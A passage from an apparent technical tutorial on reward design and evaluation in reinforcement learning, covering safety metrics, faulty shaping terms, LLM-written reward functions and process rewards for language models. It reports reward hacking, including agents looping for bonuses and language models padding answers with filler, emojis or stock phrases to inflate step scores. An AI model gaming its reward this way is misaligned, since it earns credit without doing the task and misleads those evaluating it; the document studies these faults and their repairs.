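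A narrow margin at either cut-off can also decide the result. On Point Goal, TRPO with an adaptive penalty has the best safety probability under the rule, at 0.79, with a safe reward of 0.09. RCPO has a higher safety probability, 0.85, but is not eligible because its safe reward is −0.01. The standard deviations of these safe rewards are 0.29 and 0.37, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The 50 per cent cut-off is also generous. A second version of SB-TRPO, which uses a critic, had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 0.51. Under the rule it would beat the main version, which had a safe reward of 1.6, even though it was unsafe in almost half of its episodes.

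A more direct repair is to add a constant B to the return of every episode before setting the unsafe ones to zero. The score then becomes

safe reward + B × safety probability

so B is the amount of return that the evaluator would give up to make one more episode safe. On Point Goal, the scores are:

| Method | B = 0 | B = 2 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
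| CPO | −1.3 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | −0.4 | 6.6 |
| CUP | 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Robot that never moves | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The idle robot ranks above SB-TRPO once B exceeds 5. If any unsafe event is a catastrophe, B should be far higher, and an evaluator should prefer the idle robot to any of the trained agents. For a smaller B, the ranking depends on the evaluator's judgement, as it does with a penalty weight. Reporting return and safety probability separately lets readers apply their own value of B.

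The same fix works in training. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of deterrent as CaT, in which an agent loses current and future reward after a violation. Because rewards in Safety Gymnasium can be negative, they add a fixed positive constant during training. They prove that this adds a term proportional to the probability that the agent has not yet lost its reward through a violation. They report rewards without the constant so that their results remain comparable with other studies.

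### Scores relative to another agent

Returns from different tasks have different scales, so researchers often normalise them before averaging. In their 2019 Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues divided each agent's return by that of PPO trained without any constraint. They did the same for the cost per step over all of training. They also divided the final policy's cost above the limit by PPO's cost above the limit. If the limit is 25 and PPO has a cost of 100, an agent with a cost of 40 has a normalised violation of 15/75, or 0.2.

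| Average over 18 environments | Return | Violation | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that satisfies it, so CPO's high return does not count in its favour. Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. With the four-legged robot, PPO with an adaptive penalty had a normalised return of 0.0, roughly what a robot that never moved would earn.

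Dividing by the reference agent's return works only if that return is positive, as it was in all of these environments. If PPO returned −10 and another agent returned −20, the worse agent would have a normalised return of 2. The method therefore can't be used with a reward such as minus the distance to the goal.

A constrained method can also earn a higher return than unconstrained PPO. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster set of safety tasks, including a version of the Goal task with the same form of reward, and trained each agent for 500 million steps. On level 2, PPO returned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS, a constrained method, returned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, which would be 2.4 on Ray and colleagues' scale. In one sample episode on level 1, another constrained method drove round most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for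 PPO. The *CRAX* arena has walls and more goals than Safety Gymnasium's, so these returns are not comparable with those of Wagner and colleagues, but they do show that a safe policy need not give up much reward.

Tomilin and colleagues pick the winner on each task by taking the method with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. On level 1 of the Goal task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 exceeded the limit, so PPO with an adaptive penalty won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. A difference of 0.2 in average cost is too small to justify calling one policy safe and the other unsafe. They publish both return and cost, so readers can see how close the decision was.

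Another normalisation, common in research on learning from recorded data, uses the lowest and highest returns in the data set:

(return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses this formula and divides the cost by its limit, so a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The formula preserves the order of returns, including negative ones, but a score of 0 now stands for the worst recorded episode instead of an idle robot. If the recorded returns run from −5 to 25, an idle robot scores 0.17 and a robot that retreats for a return of −1.5 scores 0.12. Both scores are positive, so the sign no longer shows that the second robot did worse than standing still. Dividing the cost by its limit fails when the limit is 0.

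### A sweep in which doing nothing scored best

SafeLife tests whether an agent can complete a task without disturbing its surroundings. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced this set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells live or die at each step. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) explains that no cells appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it.

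Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when researchers trained agents with a range of penalty weights for such side effects. They scored each agent by

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

In the pattern-creation task, agents have to fill marked squares with living cells while fragile patterns are in the way. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps earns no reward and causes no side effects, so it scores 0. Every trained agent in the sweep scored below 0. Some earned a moderately high reward and others caused few side effects, but none did both.

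The weights in the formula make this a demanding test. If reward and side effects are both fractions of their maximum, an agent that completes half the task in 1,000 steps earns 37.5 points and loses them all once its side effects exceed about 19 per cent. Whether a score is negative therefore depends partly on how heavily the evaluator weighs side effects. Still, comparing the score with the idle agent's gives it a meaning it would not have alone.

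In the easier pattern-removal task, most agents scored above zero. Changing the penalty weight made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, reward fell quickly, and side effects dropped to near zero only after the agents had stopped attempting the task. At weights in between, both reward and safety were poor. In a navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. A designer who tries only two or three penalty weights could miss such a sudden change, or keep looking for a good compromise that the method cannot reach.

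### What to report

Five measurements, taken on the same test episodes, are enough to expose most of these problems.

1. **Idle baseline.** Run an agent that issues no motor commands and report all the other measurements for it too. Its return is 0 in the Goal task but not under a minus-distance reward, and its cost may be above 0 where obstacles move, as in Safety Gym's Button task. An untrained agent is a poor substitute. On a walking task with a speed limit, Tomilin and colleagues found that untrained agents started near −175 in Safety Gymnasium and near −10 in their own version, mainly because the two programs handle extreme random commands differently.

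2. **Goals reached.** Count completed goals per episode separately from the distance reward. In tasks without goals, use the nearest equivalent, such as laps or distance travelled.

3. **Raw return.** Give the undiscounted return before normalisation and without any safety penalty. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tests, a method that penalises violations had an average return of −135 on a reaching task whose own reward is never negative. The total must therefore include the penalty, and it says little about how well the arm reached its target. The number of seeds matters as well. In their tests, the 95 per cent interval extended about 40 per cent of the mean either side with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. Near a return of zero, such percentages are meaningless, so the interval should be in units of return.

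4. **Cost.** Give the average cost per episode, the limit and the cost during training. If episodes can end early, add their average length. Eckel and colleagues found that one method looked safer than another early in training on a hopping task, partly because its episodes were much shorter.

5. **Safety probability.** State the number of test episodes behind it. With 50 episodes, a measured probability of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.07. Even 50 safe episodes out of 50 are compatible with an unsafe episode about once in every 17.

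## Finding and repairing a shaping term that rewards the wrong behaviour

The measurements in the previous section can show that an agent is doing badly, but not which reward term is responsible. Each term a designer adds further specifies what the agent should do, and the agent maximises the sum of the terms. If one term gives enough reward, the agent can collect that reward and leave the task undone.

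*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a published reward that penalises changing lanes. The penalty usually encourages calm driving, but it also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Nobody minds a lane change in itself, so an agent that risks a collision to avoid one gains nothing that people want. Fuel use is different because people do care about its cost. If the weights are right, using more fuel to avoid a collision improves the drive overall.

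### Signs in the training log

Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the task reward and the shaping term separately and to report both returns. Recording each term on its own makes several faults visible during training:

| Sign | What to record | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped return rises but task success does not | Success rate and the total from each term | The agent has learned the early stages and needs more time |
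| Timeouts outscore successes | Shaped return by type of ending, discounted and undiscounted | The term is potential-based and only the undiscounted totals are misleading |
| The agent keeps returning to the same states | Visits to each state, or distance travelled per unit of progress | The agent sees little of the map and is searching |
| The agent stands still near hazards | Speed, distance to the nearest hazard and cost | Waiting is the safe choice at that moment |

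To find out whether the reward is at fault, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with the unwanted behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. Suppose a shaping term gives a reward of 0.02 for every step forward and reaching the goal gives 1. An agent that walks in circles for 300 steps gets a return of 6. If it reached the goal on its fortieth step forward, it would get 1.8. With γ = 0.99 the discounted returns are 1.90 and 1.34, so the agent still does better by circling.

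A designer can make the same comparison before any training, using episodes written by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for this comparison that measures how well a person's preferences between sets of episodes agree with the preferences the reward implies. The score can mislead the designer if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants.

### How people design rewards

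Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They judged that 13 clearly included shaping, although this is partly a matter of opinion because few of the papers discussed it. They studied ten papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight of these used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

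They then compared the undiscounted returns of a drive in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards could be checked this way, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

A second test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that must succeed for driving to be exactly as good as staying parked. Then

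return when parked = p × return for a success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

For example, suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 50 for progress minus a penalty of 100. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 1/3, so a policy could crash on more than half its trips and still score higher than one that stays parked. For driving to score higher only when there is less than one crash per million kilometres, the return for a crash would have to be about −10 million.

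Knox and colleagues converted each reward's break-even point into kilometres per crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still break even. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, but the others show that a crash penalty can look plausible and still be far too small.

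A very large collision penalty may teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward then sets the right trade-off, although the agent may still keep habits it learned while the penalty was small.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, changed the reward and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

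Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The experts chose a learning method, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. Even in this simple task, 53 per cent of them wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended.

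A common cause was that experts judged each state on its own, while the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert assigns sensible-looking rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for not being hungry. If food and water are ten steps apart, an agent that eats until it is thirsty earns about 10 at the food, loses 10 on the walk to the water and earns 5.5 while drinking and walking back. That is 5.5 in 31 steps, or 0.18 per step, even if it never becomes thirsty on the way back. An agent that stays at the water, drinking and never eating, earns about 0.5 per step.

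Booth and colleagues also found that trial and error had led 68 per cent of the experts to overfit the reward to their learning method or its settings. In a separate experiment, they trained agents with 5,196 rewards for the same grid world. The ranking of the rewards at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 was largely unrelated to their ranking at γ = 0.8. A designer who changes the discount factor or the learning method should therefore test the reward again. Tuning the reward on only one of two learning methods can also make a comparison between them unfair.

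### Rewards written by language models

A language model can carry out this trial and error automatically. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write shaping functions in Python for PPO agents. Their main tests used nine grid tasks with sparse rewards, such as DoorKey, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal.

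In the one-shot version, the model wrote a function from a description of the task, and an agent trained with it for 3,000 episodes. In the refined version, an agent first trained for 500 episodes as a trial. The model then received its own code, the results and any warnings, and rewrote the function, up to three times. A new agent trained for 3,000 episodes with the final function.

The one-shot functions had two common faults. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, small rewards on every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, as in the example above, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes. In the second, the model got details of the environment wrong, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Less often, the bonuses were too small to help.

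After each trial run, a program warned of flooding if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20 per cent. It warned of weak shaping if the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate below 10 per cent.

One DoorKey run shows how the model repaired a reward function. The first function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, so holding it for 25 steps gave the same reward as opening the door. The success rate in the trial run was 29 per cent. The model removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further across the map, which raised the success rate to 67 per cent. Another revision raised it to 78 per cent. The final function gave no reward for exploring and penalised the agent for getting stuck, and a new agent trained with it succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes.

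These are the average success rates over ten seeds, in per cent:

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

Refinement helped most where the task had clear intermediate steps and an unshaped agent almost never succeeded. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room containing lava, the one-shot functions did considerable harm, and refinement undid only part of that harm. Extra training does not explain the gains. With the same total of 4,500 episodes, unshaped agents reached 4.7 per cent on DoorKey and agents with one-shot functions reached 57.9 per cent.

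The warnings themselves may have contributed little. The refined version's prompt also included a fixed list of common mistakes, such as paying a bonus on every step. Wang and colleagues removed first the warnings and then the list as well:

| Information given for the rewrite | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Results and list of mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
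| Results only | 68.6 | 11.5 |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. On KeyCorridor, adding the list to the bare results made a clear difference. Wang and colleagues then gave the one-shot version the same list and a full description of the environment, and compared it with refinement on both tasks, using three language models. Refinement raised the average in five of the six comparisons, by up to 15.7 points, and lowered it by 5.6 points in the sixth. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A designer can provide a complete description and a list of known mistakes from the start with little effort, while the benefit of the later repairs is less certain.

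The flooding warning could also be wrong. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door may earn more than 0.5 in bonuses before it reaches the goal, although it is making progress. In a test with three seeds, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent with this warning switched off. But it fell to 18 per cent with another warning switched off, even though that warning could never have been triggered in such short trial runs. Differences of this size can evidently arise by chance, so the test doesn't show how much harm false warnings do.

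The warning failed on two simulated running tasks that have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000, so it reported flooding every time, which led the language model to remove useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on whether the return was falling or stagnating. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. On one of the tasks, a hopping robot, training for longer with the standard reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original refinement method on the same number of episodes.

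Checks against task success also fail if the measure of success is faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods that use language models to write and revise rewards. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors watched videos of the behaviour and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much reward.

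In another task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Viewers cannot see force in a video, and the raters' judgements of task completion agreed only weakly with the benchmark on these assistance tasks. The log therefore needs to include physical quantities such as force, as well as videos and success rates.

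### Rewriting, capping and cancelling a bonus

A designer who has found the faulty term can sometimes rewrite it as a difference of potentials. A bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key becomes a potential of 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.198 for picking up the key and loses 0.002 on each step it keeps it. It loses 0.2 if it drops the key, so it cannot gain by dropping the key and picking it up again. It also loses 0.2 if it still holds the key when the episode ends, because the terminal potential is zero.

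Rewriting the term as a difference of potentials restores the guarantee about the best policy, but only some terms can take this form. A reward for every step forward cannot, because it accumulates when the agent walks in a loop, whereas differences of potential cancel. The designer also can no longer use the term to change which policy is optimal. If the term expressed something people want, such as gentle movement around a patient, it belongs in the task reward or the cost.

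Another way to stop loops is to limit how often the agent can receive a bonus. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow instructions such as "put the purple ball next to the blue key". It gives a bonus λ (here a bonus size, not a penalty weight) for completing a simpler subtask, such as going to the purple ball, at most once per subtask in each episode. It learns which subtasks are relevant by recording what the agent did in successful episodes.

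Even with a cap, the shaped reward could still favour a longer route that passes more subtasks. When the agent succeeds, the system therefore uses the last step to cancel all the bonuses from that episode. For each bonus λ given at step t in an episode that ends at step N, it subtracts λ/γ^(N−t), which has the same discounted value as the original bonus. With γ = 0.99, bonuses of 0.1 at steps 20 and 50 give a deduction of about 0.39 at step 100. Every successful episode then has the same discounted return as it would without shaping.

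Failed episodes keep their bonuses, since cancelling those too might remove the benefit for exploration. To prevent failure from becoming the better choice, λ must be small enough that all the bonuses together are worth less than the slowest possible success:

λ < γᴴ × r_H / (number of subtasks)

Here H is the time limit and r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment. One of the tasks has a limit of 128 steps and 36 possible subtasks, and the reward for success is between 2 and 20, depending on speed. With γ = 0.99, λ has to be below about 0.015, which may be too small to help. If the designer knows that the best policy needs at most 20 steps and that only five subtasks are available, the bound on λ rises to about 2.8. But if either assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

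The deduction can also be large. In a 500-step episode, the deduction for a bonus from the first step is about 150 times the bonus, so the agent's first success could look like a failure. An agent that completed several subtasks and then stepped into lava would also keep its bonuses, so stepping into lava needs a separate penalty or cost.

Mirchandani and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with three seeds each. It sped up learning on four of them, including one where the agent has to find the right key before it can open a door. It made no difference where the subtasks were almost as hard as the task itself, and little difference on a task with over 1.5 million possible instructions. The method also needed 15,000 labelled examples for each subtask to recognise when the agent had completed it.

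### Removing the shaping during training

A designer can also accept that a shaping term is wrong and use it only at the beginning of training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter*, trained a policy that adjusts a drone's speed limit ten times per second while a conventional program plans the path. They wanted the drone to fly fast without collisions, emergency stops or planning failures. The penalty for these failures was rare and somewhat unpredictable, so the agent learned poorly from the real objective alone.

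The first stage of training therefore used a dense reward based on a hand-written estimate of danger, which depended on the distance, size and number of nearby obstacles. The agent received more reward for flying slowly when the estimate was high and for flying fast when it was low. The second stage returned to the simple reward for speed. Both stages penalised failures.

Over 50 simulated flights, the drone succeeded about as often with the resulting policy as with a constant speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, but flew considerably faster. Policies trained with only one of the two stages did worse. After the first stage alone, for example, the drone sometimes accelerated round a corner that hid an obstacle, because the hand-written estimate did not account for what the camera could not see. Zhao and colleagues attribute the first stage's weakness to "inaccurate human knowledge" in the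 reward.

The second stage may not undo everything the agent learned in the first. Before the second stage, Zhao and colleagues also froze the part of the network that processes the map, so the agent kept the features it had learned from the hand-written reward. They caution that the scheme may not carry over to agents that control something other than the speed limit.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target up to 5 metres away within 6 seconds. The task reward depended on the robot's distance from the target and came only in the last second. At first, the robot also earned an auxiliary reward for moving towards the target. The program removed this reward once the task reward reached half of its maximum.

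If the extra reward had stayed in place, it would have penalised a robot for walking around an obstacle. Removing it leaves only the intended trade-offs in the final stage of training, but the designer has to choose when to remove it. If it is removed too early, the robot may stop finding the target. If the threshold for removing it is too high, a robot kept on a poor route by the extra reward may never reach that threshold. Rudin and colleagues did not test other thresholds. A designer can keep logging the removed term, without adding it to the reward, to see whether the agent still behaves as if it were included.

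They did test what happens if the robot earns the task reward on every step instead of only at the end. The table shows the hardest version of each obstacle that the robot could pass in at least 95 per cent of attempts:

| Obstacle | Reward on every step | Reward in the last second |
|---|---|---|
| Height of stairs | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Width of gap | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

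With the dense reward, the robot earned less if it slowed down or took a longer route. It learned aggressive movements that Rudin and colleagues considered too risky for the real robot. The sparse reward, however, was harder for the critic to predict, and changing only the random seed could make a training run fail.

### How discounting taught a robot to wait

The robot also received small penalties throughout the episode, for example for high motor torques and collisions, and these penalties were larger while it was walking. Discounting favours postponing them, and Rudin and colleagues found that the robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run to the target.

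To see the incentive in a simplified case, suppose the episode lasts 300 steps, the penalty on each step is the square of the robot's speed, and the robot only has to arrive by the end. Without discounting, the total penalty is lowest when the robot walks at a constant speed. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is lowest when the robot speeds up by about 1 per cent on every step, so that it finishes about 20 times as fast as it started. The undiscounted penalty is then about two-thirds higher than at constant speed. The real robot would use more energy and make its most violent movements just before arriving.

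Raising γ to 0.999 would reduce the difference between the first and last speeds to about 35 per cent, but values closer to 1 make it harder for the critic to learn accurate estimates. Rudin and colleagues instead added a stalling penalty of 1 for every step on which the robot is slower than 0.1 metres per second and more than 0.5 metres from the target.

This new term needs the same checks as any other. A robot can avoid the penalty by creeping along at 0.11 metres per second or walking in circles. The penalty also applies when the robot should stop, for instance while a person crosses its path. A safe pause of 20 steps can reduce the undiscounted reward by up to 20, so the robot may learn to squeeze past instead. In a task with a safety cost, the stalling penalty therefore raises the penalty weight needed to make the robot wait. The designer could suspend the stalling penalty near people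 or hazards, but the robot could then learn to avoid it by waiting near a hazard.

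## Step-by-step rewards for language models

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and ends the episode itself by producing an end token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action is the next token.

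For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This task reward is sparse. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes similarly sparse rewards for agents that use tools over many turns, where only the last token of the run receives a reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the model answer the same problem several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, instead of a critic. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem on which every answer fails. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, gives an example in which all 192 attempts, in 24 groups, earned zero reward.

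### Scoring each step

A process reward model makes the reward dense. It is a second neural network that reads the problem and the answer so far, then scores the latest step, often by estimating the probability that the step is correct.

The scores depend on how the designer labels the training examples. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used PRM800K, a data set in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) labelled steps automatically. Another model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

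This automatic label is lenient. If a solution has only a 10 per cent chance of finishing correctly after a given step, at least one of eight attempts still succeeds 57 per cent of the time. The label also measures whether success is still possible, not whether the step helped. A step that repeats the previous one usually leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it tends to get the same label.

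### How the sign of the score affects length

If the training method adds up the step scores, the model can change its total by writing more or fewer steps. At +0.2 a step, a 20-step answer gets 4 and a 5-step answer gets 1, so the longer answer scores higher. The totals become −4 and −1 at −0.2 a step, which favors the shorter answer. This is the same incentive to stop early as in the quitting calculation, except that the model stops by writing the end token instead of entering the pit.

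The sign of a step reward can depend on whether the reward is a probability or its logarithm. Suppose the process reward model gives every step a probability of 0.82 of being correct. If the reward is this probability, each step adds 0.82 to the total, which favours long answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the logarithm of the probability, which is never positive. Each step then adds about −0.2, so the same probabilities favour short answers.

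*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar result for single tokens. If each token's reward is its log-probability under a model trained on example answers, stopping immediately gives the highest total reward wherever the end token is at least as probable as any other. To fix this, the paper subtracts from each reward the token's log-probability under a reference model, so that rewards can be positive or negative.

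Gao and colleagues observed the opposite problem when step scores were positive. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step earned a score of at most 1. In one example, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but the model then kept adding steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return reached 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps even if every step earns the maximum score.

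The process reward model had scored the filler far below the real steps, but a low positive score still adds to the total. Subtracting a constant from every score would only partly help. With a constant of 0.5, filler scored at 0.15 would lose 0.35, but a copy of a useful step, scored at 0.95, would still earn 0.45. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that a length penalty could still leave the padded version with a higher return than the original.

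Later systems have had related problems. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the steps before the first error. This can inflate the number of steps, so the method withholds the reward from the end of that stretch. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned to repeat identical ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Process reward models also tend to favour wordier steps, which can lengthen answers without adding steps. *CoLD* (2025) tries to remove this bias.

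*Cliff* (2026) calculates how much credit a wrong answer can safely receive for the text before its first mistake. In its data, a correct answer was about 30 per cent as long as the longest answer. If each valid token in a wrong answer earned half as much as a token in a correct one, a wrong answer of maximum length could earn more in total than the correct answer. To prevent this, the rate per token for wrong answers must be below about 30 per cent of the rate for correct ones. The main experiments set it to zero, which also removes any gain from lengthening a wrong answer.

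### Differences, caps and minimums

A designer can combine the same step scores in several ways. The table compares answers of 5 and 20 steps, assuming the question alone has a score of 0 and every step has the score shown.

| Reward | Score of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | +0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of scores | −0.2 | −1 | −4 |
| Change in score since the last step | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
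| Score minus 0.5, capped at 0 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Lowest score | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When each step's reward is the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel as the potentials did in the invariance proof. The total is the last score minus the score of the question, so extra steps earn nothing unless they improve the last score. With a cap, good steps earn zero and bad steps lose reward, so padding earns nothing. But if the threshold is too high, ordinary steps also lose reward, which favors short answers.

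Gao and colleagues tested both ideas. They subtract scores in the opposite order from potential-based shaping, so each step earns its own score minus the next step's, and the last step's score is ignored. The total reward is then the first step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. Because the model writes the first step, it can still gain up to 1 by making that step look good, which is a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

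The formula also leaves a small incentive to delay finishing. At any step before the last, the remaining reward is that step's score plus the reward for the final answer, while at the last step it is only the reward for the final answer. A filler step that scores 0.15 therefore earns slightly more than finishing. Capping the scores first removes this advantage, since no capped score is positive.

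These are the percentage accuracies of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH test set. The model either always chose the most probable token or sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most probable tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With summed scores, after the first of five passes | 11.2 | 14.7 |
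| With capped scores | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With differences | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With capped differences | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The repairs prevented the collapse but improved accuracy only slightly over the sparse reward alone. The gain from 30.6% to 31.4% means 43 more of the 5,000 test problems were solved. Across six models, adding capped differences changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models always chose the most probable token. When they sampled tokens instead, accuracy rose for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The step scores may have added little because these models already solved many problems before training and so could learn a lot from the sparse reward.

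*Stop Summation* takes the lowest score instead, on the grounds that one wrong step can spoil an answer however good the others are. One of its examples is a nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are planning and the other six are the solution:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
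| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training discourages every step up to the worst one. The experiments used a softened minimum, a weighted average in which low scores get most of the weight.

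Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training. With the minimum score instead of the sum, the model reached 49.3 per cent without using the known answers, compared with 48.3 per cent for a model trained only on correct answers. Using the minimum also took about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

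Adding the known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. That is 5 points higher than training on correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the difference is nine problems out of 40. The same combination also led on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so there is better evidence that it has a lead than for how large the lead is.

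When the total is the minimum step score, an extra step can lower it but never raise it. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on step scores, the model learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether another follows. The model began producing these replies at training step 270, much later than the collapse with summed scores.

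The baseline can create an incentive to use fewer steps. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from each step's reward. Suppose every answer has a total reward of 0.6 and the others have three steps each, so the baseline is 0.2 per step. A six-step answer then scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, while a one-step answer scores 0.4. The model learned to put everything into a single, extremely long step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length instead of the answer's own length.

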